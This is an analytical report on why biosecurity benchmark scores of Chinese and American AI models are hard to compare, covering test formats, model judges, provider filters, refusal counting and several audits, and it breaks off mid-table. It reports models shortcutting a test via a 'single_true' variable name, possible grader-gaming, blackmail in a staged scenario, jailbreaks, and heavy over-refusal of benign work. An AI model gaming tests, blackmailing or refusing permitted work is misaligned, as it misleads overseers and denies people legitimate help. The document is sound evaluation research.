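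VCT-v2 is a separate version of VCT that SecureBio made more resistant to shortcuts, which are clues that let a model find the answer without the knowledge the question is meant to test. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on both versions. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on VCT and 57.7% on VCT-v2. The change of version makes hardly any difference for these two models, but it might make a large one for a model that relied more on shortcuts. A Chinese model's VCT score therefore still shouldn't be compared with an American model's VCT-v2 score until someone has run both versions on the Chinese model.

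Models have taken shortcuts in practice. In a test that OpenAI has since retired, a model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some intermediate versions of the model worked this out from a variable name in the test software that contained "single_true". OpenAI found the flaw, which the final scores would not have revealed, by reading records of the model's work.

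ProtocolQA is the clearest example of two test formats sharing one name. OpenAI converted LAB-Bench's 108 public multiple-choice ProtocolQA questions into short-answer questions, which it considers harder and more realistic. A multiple-choice score for GLM-5.2 would therefore look very good beside GPT-6 Astra's short-answer score of 41.36%, even if GLM-5.2 were the weaker model.

No standard correction exists for a change of question format. OpenAI expects open-ended questions to be harder than multiple choice on ProtocolQA. Ho and Berg point out that on VCT, both the open-ended format and ordinary multiple choice were easier for models than selecting every true statement. A reader who assumed from ProtocolQA that written answers lower scores would therefore adjust a VCT figure in the wrong direction.

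LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues' successor to LAB-Bench, adds another choice. Testers can give a model the questions with no tools, with tools, or as a task for an agent, a model that works through many steps on its own. Two LABBench2 scores on the same questions can therefore reflect quite different tasks.

### What marks the answers

On VCT, a model gets credit for a question only if it judges every statement correctly, but another tester might give partial credit for each correct judgment. In the invented example below, two models answer four questions with five statements each.

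| | Model A: statements judged correctly | Model B: statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Question 2 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Question 3 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Question 4 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Score with partial credit | 12 of 20, or 60% | 17 of 20, or 85% |
| All-or-nothing score | 2 of 4, or 50% | 1 of 4, or 25% |

The same answers put Model B 25 points ahead under one rule and 25 points behind under the other. Both rules are reasonable, since all-or-nothing marking makes sense if one mistake would ruin an experiment, and partial credit better shows how much a model knows about the subject.

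All-or-nothing marking can also enlarge a gap without reversing it. If a model judges each statement correctly with probability *p* and its mistakes are independent, its chance of getting full marks on a question with *n* statements is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With five statements, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 59% and one that is right 85% scores 44%, so a gap of 5 points becomes 15. VCT questions have four to ten statements, and with ten the 90% model would score 35%. Real mistakes are not independent, but the example shows why a 15-point gap on VCT may represent a very different gap in knowledge from a 15-point gap on an ordinary multiple-choice test.

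Written answers can be graded with a rubric, which lists the points that a good answer should contain, often with a weight for each. The scientists who created LifeSciBench wrote a separate rubric for every task. If one rubric gives most of its marks for diagnosing a failed experiment and another for proposing a repair, the same answer can pass under the first and fail under the second.

Since experts are slow and expensive, testers often use a second model as the judge, either to apply the rubric or to compare an answer with a reference. Let *a* be the share of answers that are correct. If the judge accepts a share *s* of the correct answers and a share *f* of the incorrect ones, the reported score is *sa* + *f*(1 − *a*). Suppose a model gets 40% of its answers right. A lenient judge that accepts 95% of the correct answers and 15% of the incorrect ones will report a score of 47%. A strict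 judge that accepts 85% and 2% will report about 35%, which is 12 points lower for the same answers.

Testers can check a model judge against human experts and revise it, as Ho and Berg note OpenAI did several times for one of its o3 tests. Revision makes the judge more accurate, but scores from before and after may differ. LABBench2 uses a model judge for some question categories and a program with fixed rules for others, so changing the judge affects only part of the total score. SecureBio's safeguard test, BioTIER, uses a panel of models to identify "soft" refusals, in which a model replies without really answering. A tester who counted only outright refusals would report a lower refusal rate for the same replies.

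A grader can also reward the wrong skill. In another test that OpenAI has retired, models designed DNA sequences to attract particular proteins, and other AI systems predicted how well the designs would do this. OpenAI worried that a more capable model might learn to imitate those systems' mistakes and score higher without getting better at biology. The newer Critical-level tests use unpublished laboratory measurements instead. These tests are better evidence of real ability, but outsiders can't repeat them without the data.

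### How far a shared test helps

Defenders of outside comparisons can reply that VCT avoids most of these problems. It appears in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards, SecureBio runs it on American and Chinese models, and it has one set of questions and one answer key. The standard format doesn't use a model as a judge.

The results for GPT-6 Astra are a rough test of this reply, because two organisations ran VCT on the model. OpenAI reported 55.78% and SecureBio 57.8%. At least part of the difference arises because SecureBio excluded refused questions, while OpenAI counted them as failures. The gap of about 2 points is much smaller than the 26 to 46 points that models lost between LAB-Bench and LABBench2. For at least this model, using the same questions and answer key led to similar figures from the developer and an outside tester.

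The reply is much weaker for GLM-5.2 and other text-only models, which cannot take the full test. The test also covers only one part of biology. SecureBio's other knowledge tests include the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) and World-Class Biology (WCB), which covers highly specialised topics. GPT-6 Astra set a new record on VCT, but it scored 61.6% on WCB, against 67.6% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra did better than GPT-6 Astra on VCT and HPCT but worse on WCB. The choice of test can therefore change the order of two models from the same company, even when the same organisation tests both, so a single VCT result cannot show whether a Chinese model is behind an American one in biology generally.

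HPCT and WCB could fill some of that gap, but as SecureBio's *2025 in Review* explains, they are not public. Other testers therefore can't check SecureBio's scores, and anyone comparing Chinese and American models on these tests has to rely on SecureBio alone.

To help assess misuse risk, a shared test also has to measure something a wrongdoer would need. Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative about this than LAB-Bench or WMDP, because it asks about practical knowledge that people usually gain in the laboratory. They are more doubtful about ProtocolQA, which inserts artificial errors into published procedures. A person who wanted the correct procedure could look it up. Even VCT does not test physical skill or access to equipment.

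It would be fairly easy to create more overlap. ProtocolQA Open-Ended uses public questions, so OpenAI could publish its marking instructions and let outsiders run the same version on Chinese models. OpenAI could also test those models itself, but readers would then have to trust that a competitor had tried hard enough to get good answers from them.

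## Hosted services with filters and downloaded weights

Two testers can get different results from the same model, even with the same questions and answer key, if one uses a hosted service with filters and the other runs the downloaded weights without them.

### The path of a request

Suppose a student uses a consumer app to ask a Chinese model why a laboratory test for a plant virus keeps giving false positives. The developer's software adds hidden instructions, called a system prompt, and may run the question through a filter. If the question passes, the model can answer or decline. A second filter may then check the answer, and the app can remove text already on the screen. Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) offers a moderation service for building such checks. It advises customers to end the conversation after one class of violation and to withdraw the user's message after another.

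With the developer's API, the student's own software sends the question and can supply its own system prompt, but the developer can still filter both the question and the answer. Moonshot AI's *Error codes* lists an error that the sender gets instead of an answer when "the input or model output triggered content safety review". Because the same error covers both cases, a tester can't tell from it whether the question never reached the model or the model's answer was withheld. Moonshot AI lists the same "high risk" rejection for its coding product.

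A third-party host can add its own filter without changing the model, or use no filter at all. *Error Codes*, from the cloud company UCloud, lists a rejection for messages that fail a sensitive-content check. Apache APISIX's *ai-aliyun-content-moderation* describes an add-on for gateway software, which passes requests between users and models. The add-on rates each request and response for risks such as hate speech and violence, and rejects any that exceed a threshold the operator sets. If the operator enters the wrong access key, the check fails and the request may go through anyway, so a tester could record results from an unfiltered service while believing the filter was on.

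If the student runs the weights, the question goes straight to the model, and only a trained refusal can stop it.

| Route | System prompt | Filters | Trained refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app | Developer's, hidden from the user | Developer's | Active |
| Developer's API | Sender's | Developer's | Active |
| Third-party host | Sender's, though the host may add to it | Host's, if any | Active |
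| User's own machines | User's | None unless the user adds one | Active unless the user removes them |

Whether a hosted model answers a question can depend on how the request reaches it, even when the same company's servers run the model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested models on questions about company reports. Moonshot's API refused 20 of the questions for Kimi K2.6 as "high risk", but the model answered all 20 when a third-party proxy passed identical requests to the same Moonshot system. The refusals therefore came from something on the direct route, not from the weights.

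Filters on Chinese services also react to material unrelated to biology. In the same test, three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai, a state-owned company whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026) describes a guessing game in which models received long lists of encyclopedia summaries. Z.ai's API, serving GLM-5.3, rejected every prompt with 1,024 summaries as potentially unsafe or sensitive. Moonshot's API, serving Kimi K3, rejected prompts with 512 or 1,024 summaries. Shorter lists passed on both services. A blocked biology question on one of these services therefore doesn't by itself show caution about biology.

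Longer prompts are more likely to trigger a filter. If each summary independently had a 1 in 500 chance of triggering it, the filter would block 12% of prompts with 64 summaries and 87% of prompts with 1,024. A biology test that includes long documents could therefore lose many more questions on a filtered service than a test with only short questions. Filters can also be inconsistent. Moonshot's filter blocked one prompt ten times in a row after letting it through twice.

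### A filter on one side of the comparison

CAISI avoided the Chinese companies' filters by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers. It changed the settings of the American models to suit the purpose of each test.

| Purpose | American models | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | System-level safeguards off | No system-level safeguards |
| Safeguard tests | System-level safeguards on, as in the public versions | No system-level safeguards |

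CAISI switched off the American models' filters for the capability tests to reduce refusals and measure the most the models could do. Refusals can otherwise prevent a test from being finished. According to The Next Web, SaferAI could not finish its cyberattack test of Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently.

For the safeguard tests, CAISI wanted each model in a form that people would actually use, which for downloaded weights means no added filter.

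With these settings, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often and with more relevant detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. When CAISI added publicly known jailbreaks, GLM-5.2 still complied more often than the American models, but the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

Neither side uses a filter in the capability comparison, so differences in scores mostly reflect the models and their settings. The safeguard comparison is between an American model with its filter and GLM-5.2 without one. If a filter blocks a share *b* of the questions and the model refuses a share *r* of those that reach it, the service answers (1 − *b*)(1 − *r*) of them. Suppose that GLM-5.2 and an American model each refuse 30% of the questions they receive, and that the American filter blocks 80%. GLM-5.2 then answers 70% of the questions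 and the American service answers 14%. The filter accounts for the whole gap here, because the two models' trained refusals are equally strong.

CAISI's result therefore doesn't show whether Z.ai trains its models to refuse less often than American companies train theirs to. Running the safeguard test on American models with their filters off would help answer that, and CAISI already had unfiltered versions of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for its capability tests. The result also doesn't show how often Z.ai's own service would answer the questions, since CAISI never sent them to that service.

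CAISI ran both Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's model on its own servers without filters, so the difference in how often they complied should come mainly from their training. CAISI also tested Kimi K2.6 without adding any safeguards, but it doesn't say it hosted that model itself. If another company hosted it, that company's settings could have affected the result.

CAISI's approach also depends on having the weights. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. They ran only a selection of their cyberattack tests because of how the model was hosted.

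### Differences between countries and between companies

The American models in CAISI's safeguard tests all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. RefusalBench covers more companies, and its results suggest that these two are unusually strict.

Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts, 141 in all. The prompts in each set describe the same task, each with a different target. The benign prompt uses an ordinary human protein, the borderline prompt a protein from a more dangerous organism, and the dual-use prompt a toxin or a protein from an organism under the tightest controls. In May 2026 they gave every prompt five times to each of 19 models, and a panel of other models classified the responses. A separate set of 15 clearly harmful requests tested whether each model would refuse them.

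Refusal rates on the 141 prompts ranged from 0.1% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6.

| Model | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use | All 141 prompts | Clearly harmful set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 94.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 2.6% | 2.6% | 8.9% | 4.7% | 48.0% |
| GLM-5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
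| DeepSeek R1 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 7.8% | 96.0% |

The four Chinese model families differed widely in what they refused. Kimi K2.6 refused almost everything, including 91.5% of the benign prompts, so its high refusal rate is not evidence that it can identify dangerous requests. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Kimi overall but distinguished much better between benign and dual-use prompts. GLM-5 and Qwen answered most of the dual-use prompts but refused many of the clearly harmful ones. DeepSeek V3.2 refused only one of 75 attempts at the clearly harmful requests.

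Weidener and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the developer's jurisdiction. On the benign prompts, the median refusal rate was 4.3% for the American models and 1.5% for the Asian ones (*p* = 0.393). With only six Asian models, and very large differences among the American ones, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

CAISI's comparison of Chinese and American models is better evidence about the public services of OpenAI and Anthropic than about American models in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Amazon's Nova Pro refused 17.0% and 1.3% of the dual-use prompts in RefusalBench, so American models might have looked much less strict if CAISI had used either of those instead.

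After adjusting for task type and risk level, Weidener and colleagues estimated that the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. If the other models refused a prompt 20% of the time (odds of 1 to 4), this would mean Anthropic's models refused it 84% of the time (odds of 21 to 4). The estimate is imprecise because it relies on only four Anthropic models, and the 95% confidence interval that accounts for this runs from about 6 to 78 times.

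Of the 2,223 strict refusals from Anthropic's models, 2,218 (99.8%) had the same reason code, "safety policy". Weidener and colleagues think this points to a few standard refusal templates rather than case-by-case reasoning by the model. But their coding rule may have produced part of this pattern, because it automatically gave that code to responses that a hosting service's filter had blocked. Stronger evidence comes from the clearly harmful requests, where every refusal from an Anthropic model came back as a content-filter marker.

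Kimi K2.6's results are harder to explain. In CAISI's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biological questions than the other Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper on SecureBio's safeguard test, also ranks GLM-5.2 above Kimi K2.6. In RefusalBench, however, Kimi K2.6 refused 94.6% of prompts and GLM-5 refused only 3.3%. One possible reason is that CAISI added no filter, while Weidener and colleagues ran RefusalBench through public APIs and may have encountered Moonshot's filter. The different prompts, or changes between GLM-5 and GLM-5.2, could also be responsible. RefusalBench's 141 prompts are public, so someone with enough computing power could test the filter explanation by running them on the downloaded Kimi K2.6 weights.

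Weidener and colleagues also tested five of the models on 36 of the prompts under four system-prompt conditions: no system prompt, a researcher persona with a reminder about dual-use risks, a statement that the user was a qualified researcher, and an instruction to refuse when in doubt.

| Model | No system prompt | Researcher persona | Qualified user | Refuse when in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
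| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% |

DeepSeek R1, the only Chinese model in this part of the study, refused seven times as often under the strictest instructions as under the most permissive ones. A cautious hidden prompt could therefore make a consumer app refuse much more often than an API running the same weights. The two Claude models' refusal rates changed little, and both models refused every borderline and dual-use prompt under all four versions of the instructions. This is consistent with a filter acting before the model did.

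The DeepSeek figures also depend on the judges. One judge wrongly classified many long answers as non-responsive, so Weidener and colleagues excluded that category from the refusal count for this part of the study. Including it would have raised DeepSeek R1's refusal rate without a system prompt from 15.0% to 93.3%.

### Refusals by the filter and by the model

RefusalBench mostly infers which layer refused. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured this more directly. It tested 16 combinations of models and scaffolds, using only American models, on 107 biology tasks with three runs per task. Sixty-one were routine tasks adapted from published research, and 46 were fictional requests with a hazard hidden in the attached data.

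The researchers searched the record of each run for signs of a provider's filter, such as a fixed error phrase from OpenAI or a stop code from Anthropic. If they found none, another model read the run to judge whether the tested model had itself refused. In most of the combinations, filters caused more refusals than the models did. On the routine tasks, for example, OpenAI's filter blocked GPT-5.5 in 40% of attempts, and the model itself refused in another 4%.

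The 4% doesn't show how often GPT-5.5 would refuse without the filter, because the model never responded to the requests the filter blocked. That rate could be anywhere from 4%, if it would have answered all of those requests, to 44%, if it would have refused them all. Only a run with the filter off could narrow that range.

CAISI also used GPT-5.5 as a comparison model. If OpenAI's filter also caused GPT-5.5's refusals of CAISI's questions, it would account for much of the model's lead over GLM-5.2 on safeguards. This is only an inference, because CAISI asked sensitive questions, while Wintermute and colleagues set longer tasks for agents.

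A high refusal rate doesn't show that a filter detects real hazards. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the tasks with hidden hazards, and nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Combinations that refused many tasks of one kind also refused many of the other, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters react mainly to the wording of a request. The routine tasks often contained words such as "pathogen", while the hidden hazards could be found only by analysing the data.

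The share of refusals that comes from a filter rather than the model varies by company. LatchBio, which helped to create the benchmark, later found that nearly all of Grok 4.6's refusals came from the model itself. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) used 200 prompts and counted the responses in which the service returned no text from the model. These made up 9.5% of responses for both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.20, 3.0% for versions of Claude Opus 4.6, and 0% for Qwen. A tester therefore can't apply one standard correction to results from every American service to get results for the model alone.

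### Whether to test the service that people use

One objection to testing models without filters is that people use whole services, in which a filter can block answers the model would otherwise give. Legitimate researchers face the same limits. In LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, Patrick Boyle of the biotechnology company American Wetware said that when using leading AI models for bioengineering, "my daily experience is one of frustration".

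The objection is largely right for a closed model. Ordinary users can't switch off OpenAI's filter, so it should stay on in a test of what the public can obtain, as it did in CAISI's safeguard tests.

An open-weight model has no single service to test. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts of the same open-weight models differed in speed, in how much text they accept and in how they report errors. Refusals could differ as well. Suppose a developer's service refuses 90% of a set of questions and a third-party host refuses 5%. If 20% of users choose the developer's service and the rest use the host, the average refusal rate is 22%. If 80% choose the developer's service, it is 73%. The real shares are hard to find out. A congressional report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely but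 that much of this use is hard to track.

The average also matters little for misuse, since a person planning harm can avoid the services that refuse most.

Test results for a hosted service can also go out of date quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals rose by almost 30% after Google added API-level refusals. Testers can lose access too. After the main RefusalBench study, Weidener and colleagues had to replace two of their three judge models because they could no longer reach them through hosting services. Downloaded weights stay the same, so another tester can repeat the work later.

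A capability figure from a filtered service should not appear beside a US system-card figure from a model without filters, because the filtered service may return blank answers like those in Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3.

Which pair of configurations to compare depends on the question.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| American model with its filter on and off | The effect of the American company's filter |
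| Chinese model on the developer's service and on the tester's machines | The combined effect of the filter and other service settings |
| American and Chinese models, both without filters | The difference between the models |
| American and Chinese developers' own services | The difference between the services |
| American service and downloaded Chinese weights | The difference in what a member of the public could obtain |

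CAISI's capability tests belong in the third row and its safeguard tests in the last. Outside testers can make the second, fourth and fifth comparisons without permission if they have the computing power to run the weights. The first and third usually require an American developer to switch off its filter. OpenAI and Anthropic have done this for CAISI but may not do it for an auditor working alone.

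## How refused and blocked questions are counted

When a refusal or a filter leaves a question without an answer, the tester can count it as wrong or leave it out. Suppose a model gets *C* questions right and *W* wrong, and another *R* get no answer. Counting those as wrong gives the raw score:

raw score = *C* / (*C* + *W* + *R*)

Leaving them out gives the refusal-corrected score:

refusal-corrected score = *C* / (*C* + *W*)

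A raw score counts unanswered questions as wrong, while a corrected score leaves them out. If *r* is the share of questions without an answer, the raw score equals (1 − *r*) times the corrected one. The two scores are nearly equal when refusals are rare. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, 18 refusals remained in the final data from 23,736 attempts by models from Chinese companies, or less than 0.1%. The difference is small for GPT-6 Astra on the Virology Capabilities Test, where a refusal rate of 3.5% would be enough to explain the 2-point gap between OpenAI's raw score and SecureBio's corrected one. But if a model refuses half the questions, a corrected score of 80% becomes a raw score of 40%.

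If the model had answered every question, it could have scored anywhere from the raw score, with every missing question wrong, to (*C* + *R*) / (*C* + *W* + *R*), with all of them right. Neither figure shows where in this range it would have scored. The range is *r* wide, so if a model refuses 60% of a test, its score on the full test is uncertain by 60 percentage points.

### The audit of Kimi K3

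In a one-person audit of Kimi K3, Agarwal tested the model's behaviour and knowledge on both Moonshot's service and a third-party host. No other tester has published a replication of the biology results.

| | Moonshot's service | Third-party host |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | On | None |
| Reasoning | On | Off |
| WMDP biology questions | 93.1% came back empty | 88.9% correct |
| Harmless prompts refused or blank | 70% | 4.0% |
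| Unsafe prompts refused or blank | 98% | 86.5% |
| Honesty score | 0.94 | 0.508 |
| Blackmail in a staged scenario | 4% | 22–26% |

If Agarwal sent all 1,273 biology questions to Moonshot's service, only about 88 got an answer. K3's raw score therefore could not have exceeded about 6.9%. However it did on those 88 questions, it might have been able to answer the other 93.1% correctly.

Agarwal attributes the empty answers to Moonshot's filter. A reasoning model can also return nothing if it reaches its output limit before it starts the answer, so a blank alone doesn't prove that a filter acted. In *BixBench3*, Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026) ran K3 with maximum reasoning on the same kind of route, through the intermediary OpenRouter to Moonshot's own service. K3 scored 0.47 at repeating the data analysis in published biology studies, just behind the best model's 0.48, so Moonshot's service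 evidently doesn't return blanks for all biology or whenever reasoning is on. That fits a filter that reacts to the subject matter of WMDP, but the two tests are too different to settle whether a filter caused the blanks.

Agarwal changed the filter and the reasoning setting together, so he would need at least one more run, with reasoning on and no filter, to separate their effects. Reasoning might raise K3's biology score above 88.9%, or it might lower the score by making the model refuse more often.

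A blank answer makes a model look ignorant on a knowledge test, but it can make the model look well behaved on a test of blackmail or dishonesty, because an empty answer contains no threat or lie.

The 88.9% is itself a raw score. On the unfiltered host, K3 still refused 4.0% of the harmless prompts in a separate test. If it also refused 4% of the biology questions, its refusal-corrected score would be 92.6%. Agarwal doesn't report how many biology questions K3 refused on that host, so readers can't calculate the corrected score.

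### Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the same audit

Agarwal gave the same biology questions to three other models. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 85.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 86.7% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 26.4%. Sonnet's score is so low because a filter blocked 757 of the 1,273 questions, and these were counted as wrong. Sonnet got 336 of the other 516 questions right, or 65.1%.

Its score on the whole test depends on what one assumes about the blocked questions.

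| If Sonnet had answered the 757 blocked questions | Score on all 1,273 |
|---|---|
| All wrong | 26.4% |
| 25% right, as with random guessing | 41.2% |
| 65.1% right, as on the other questions | 65.1% |
| All right | 85.9% |

Taken at face value, the upper bound in the last row means that Sonnet would have scored below K3's 88.9% even if it had answered every blocked question correctly. The figures also put Sonnet's corrected score 20 points below that of GPT-4o, a much older model. That is hard to believe, and there are several possible explanations.

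One possible explanation for the gap is that the filter blocked the easy questions and left the hard ones. GPT-4o got about 191 questions wrong on the whole test. For it to score 65.1% on the 516 questions that reached Sonnet, about 180 of those errors would have to be on those questions, which means it would have got 98.5% of the blocked questions right. A filter is unlikely to sort questions by difficulty that precisely, so this can explain at most part of the gap.

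Another possibility is that the 516 include questions that Sonnet itself refused, which the grader then marked as wrong. If Sonnet correctly answered 85% of the questions it attempted, it attempted about 395 and gave no usable answer to about 121. In *BioTIER*, Sonnet did refuse 96.4% of the prompts that SecureBio thinks a model should refuse, the highest rate among 52 models. But in LatchBio's tests of newer Anthropic models, described below, every refusal came from the filter rather than the model.

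The filter may also have cut off some answers partway through. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found that 39 of 305 refusals on one set of medical questions contained substantial reasoning, while the other 266 were empty. If Agarwal treated only empty answers as blocked, partial ones would have counted as mistakes.

Sonnet's question-by-question logs are public, so someone could read the 180 wrong answers and find out. They could also calculate GPT-4o's score on the same 516 questions. Until then, the 65.1% is a poor estimate of what Sonnet knows. Agarwal's published error range, 62.4% to 67.7%, is also too narrow because it fits a test of 1,273 questions. With 516 questions, the range would be roughly 61% to 69%.

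### Whether the missing questions are easy or hard

A refusal-corrected score is accurate only if the model would have done about as well on the refused questions as on the rest. If a model refuses a share *r* of the questions, answers the rest with accuracy *a*, and would have answered the refused ones with accuracy *b*, its score on the whole test would have been (1 − *r*)*a* + *rb*. The raw score, which counts refusals as wrong, is too low by *rb*. The corrected score, *a*, is too high by *r*(*a* − *b*), or too low if *b* is larger than *a*.

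The corrected score is therefore closer to the truth whenever *b* is more than half of *a*. If a model gets 80% of the answered questions right, correction helps as long as it would have got more than 40% of the refused ones right. This condition is fairly easy to meet, which is the best general argument for correcting. But the corrected score may still be too inaccurate to rank two models. If *r* is 50%, *a* is 80% and *b* is 50%, the model would have scored 65% had it answered every question, but its raw score is 40% and its corrected score is 80%.

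Okonkwo and colleagues' medical tests give some evidence about *b*. Claude Fable 5 refused 222 of the 1,273 questions in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions that coincidentally has as many questions as WMDP biology. Its raw score was 79.7% and its corrected score was 96.6%. Counting refusals, it missed 258 questions, 215 of which all three comparison models answered correctly. Only 36 of the 258 were wrong answers, so at least 179 of the 222 refused questions were easy enough for all three other models to answer correctly.

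On the other tests, the refused questions were not so clearly easy. In a harder set of specialist questions, all three other models had answered the same question in only 13.0% of the cases where Fable 5 missed it. The refused questions can also cover different subjects from the answered ones. In MedQA, 92.3% of the refused questions came from the basic science part of the exam, compared with 45.1% of the questions Fable 5 answered. Its corrected score therefore gives more weight to clinical questions than the full test does.

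A corrected score can be almost meaningless when few answers remain. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions about rare diseases, and Okonkwo and colleagues could score only six answers. When they reworded the prompt and asked the refused questions again, Fable 5 answered 104 and named the right disease first in 39.4% of them. The other models did so in 20.9% to 27.7% of cases, but their scores covered the whole test. Fable 5 may be better at this task, or the 104 cases it answered may have been easier.

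### SecureBio's refusal-corrected scores

SecureBio usually corrects for refusals when it reports how much a model knows. In its assessment, a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's filter off scored 64.7% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and refused 0.1% of it. Two models, GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had higher corrected scores, but GPT-5.4 had refused 35% of the test and Opus 4 more than 90%. Opus 4 also scored higher than GPT-5.5 on a molecular biology test after refusing over half of it.

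SecureBio flagged high refusal rates instead of treating these results as clear wins for the older models. It drew a result in a fainter colour if the model had refused more than 25% of the test, and added a warning sign above 90%. The warning is needed because a model that refuses 90% of a test and gets 70% of the rest right has a raw score of 7%, but could have scored anywhere from 7% to 97% if it had answered every question.

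Even a moderate refusal rate can reverse the ranking of two models. On World-Class Biology, GPT-5.4 had a corrected score of 57.2% with about 16% of questions refused, and GPT-5.5 had 53.2% with 4.9% refused. If refusals score zero, the raw scores are about 48% for GPT-5.4 and 51% for GPT-5.5.

The formulas are based on the assumption that a refusal contains nothing worth marking, which isn't always true. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then did part of it, or suggested an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. On one planning task, it made a refusal statement in every run but still got a raw score above zero. It had no refusal-corrected score, because SecureBio excludes every run with such a statement from that score. Someone concerned with misuse would want to know what those answers contained.

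Switching off the filter before a test reduces the need for correction, but the model can still refuse on its own. With the filter off, GPT-5.5 still refused most runs on most of SecureBio's protein-design tasks, and SecureBio found it hard to draw conclusions from the few remaining runs.

SecureBio doesn't always count refusals the same way. In *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, it counts them against the models in a chart of biological capability over time. Some newer models score below older ones from the same family because their developers have added safeguards, not because they know less.

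### LatchBio's case for leaving refusals out

LatchBio also prefers corrected scores, for reasons given in *BioSecBench-Function* (Wang, Xu and colleagues), which tested AI agents on 111 tasks that involve interpreting data from biological experiments. The paper argues that a model can show its ability only on the tasks it attempts, so counting refusals as failures would penalise a model for its safeguards rather than its ability. It adds that some tasks come from dual-use research, where refusing is sometimes the right response.

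They published both scores for 22 combinations of models and scaffolds. Claude Opus 5 came first with a corrected score of 50.3%, but it had refused 17% of its attempts. With refusals counted as failures, it fell to 42.3%, behind Grok 4.6 at 44.1%. Grok's score stayed the same because it had refused only 0.6% of its attempts. Across all the combinations, counting refusals as failures lowered scores by 0 to 14 points.

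The test included no Chinese models. Grok's result suggests that a Chinese model that answered nearly every question would score about the same under both rules, but its rank would depend on how testers treated other models' refusals.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their preferred score, which excludes refused tasks. On one group of 13 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 100% with one scaffold and 58% with another, largely because it refused tasks with the first scaffold that it attempted and failed with the second. Counting refusals as failures gave scores of 38% and 36%. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single correction can remove the effect of refusals on measured ability, because the size and direction of that effect vary.

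*BioSecBench-Surveillance*, an earlier LatchBio paper (Bhasin, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2026), raises another objection, that a model could increase its corrected score by declining the tasks it was most likely to fail. The paper reports no sign that any of the tested models did this. Still, a developer that wanted a good result would have a reason to let its model refuse when unsure under the corrected rule, and to weaken the safeguards under the raw rule.

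### How each rule can change a ranking

SecureBio's *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on designing DNA fragments for a standard laboratory method of joining them. Claude Opus 4.6, an American model, refused 58% of the attempts but had a corrected score, which excludes refusals, of 1.00. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, refused 1% and scored 0.75. Counting refusals as zero lowers Opus to about 0.42 and Kimi to about 0.74, which turns Opus's lead of 0.25 into a deficit of about 0.32.

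Neither result shows how Opus would have done on the attempts it refused. If it had done as well on those as on the ones it answered, the corrected score is right and Opus is far better than Kimi at this task. If it had scored below about 0.57 on them, its overall score would have been lower than Kimi's. On another task, Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt, so they have no corrected score to compare with Kimi's 0.44, and readers can't tell which model is more capable.

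A hypothetical test of 100 questions shows that both rules can be wrong at once. Sixty are routine, and 40 are sensitive and harder. The Chinese model answers all 100, and the American model refuses the sensitive ones.

| | Chinese model | American model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions right | 48 of 60 | 51 of 60 |
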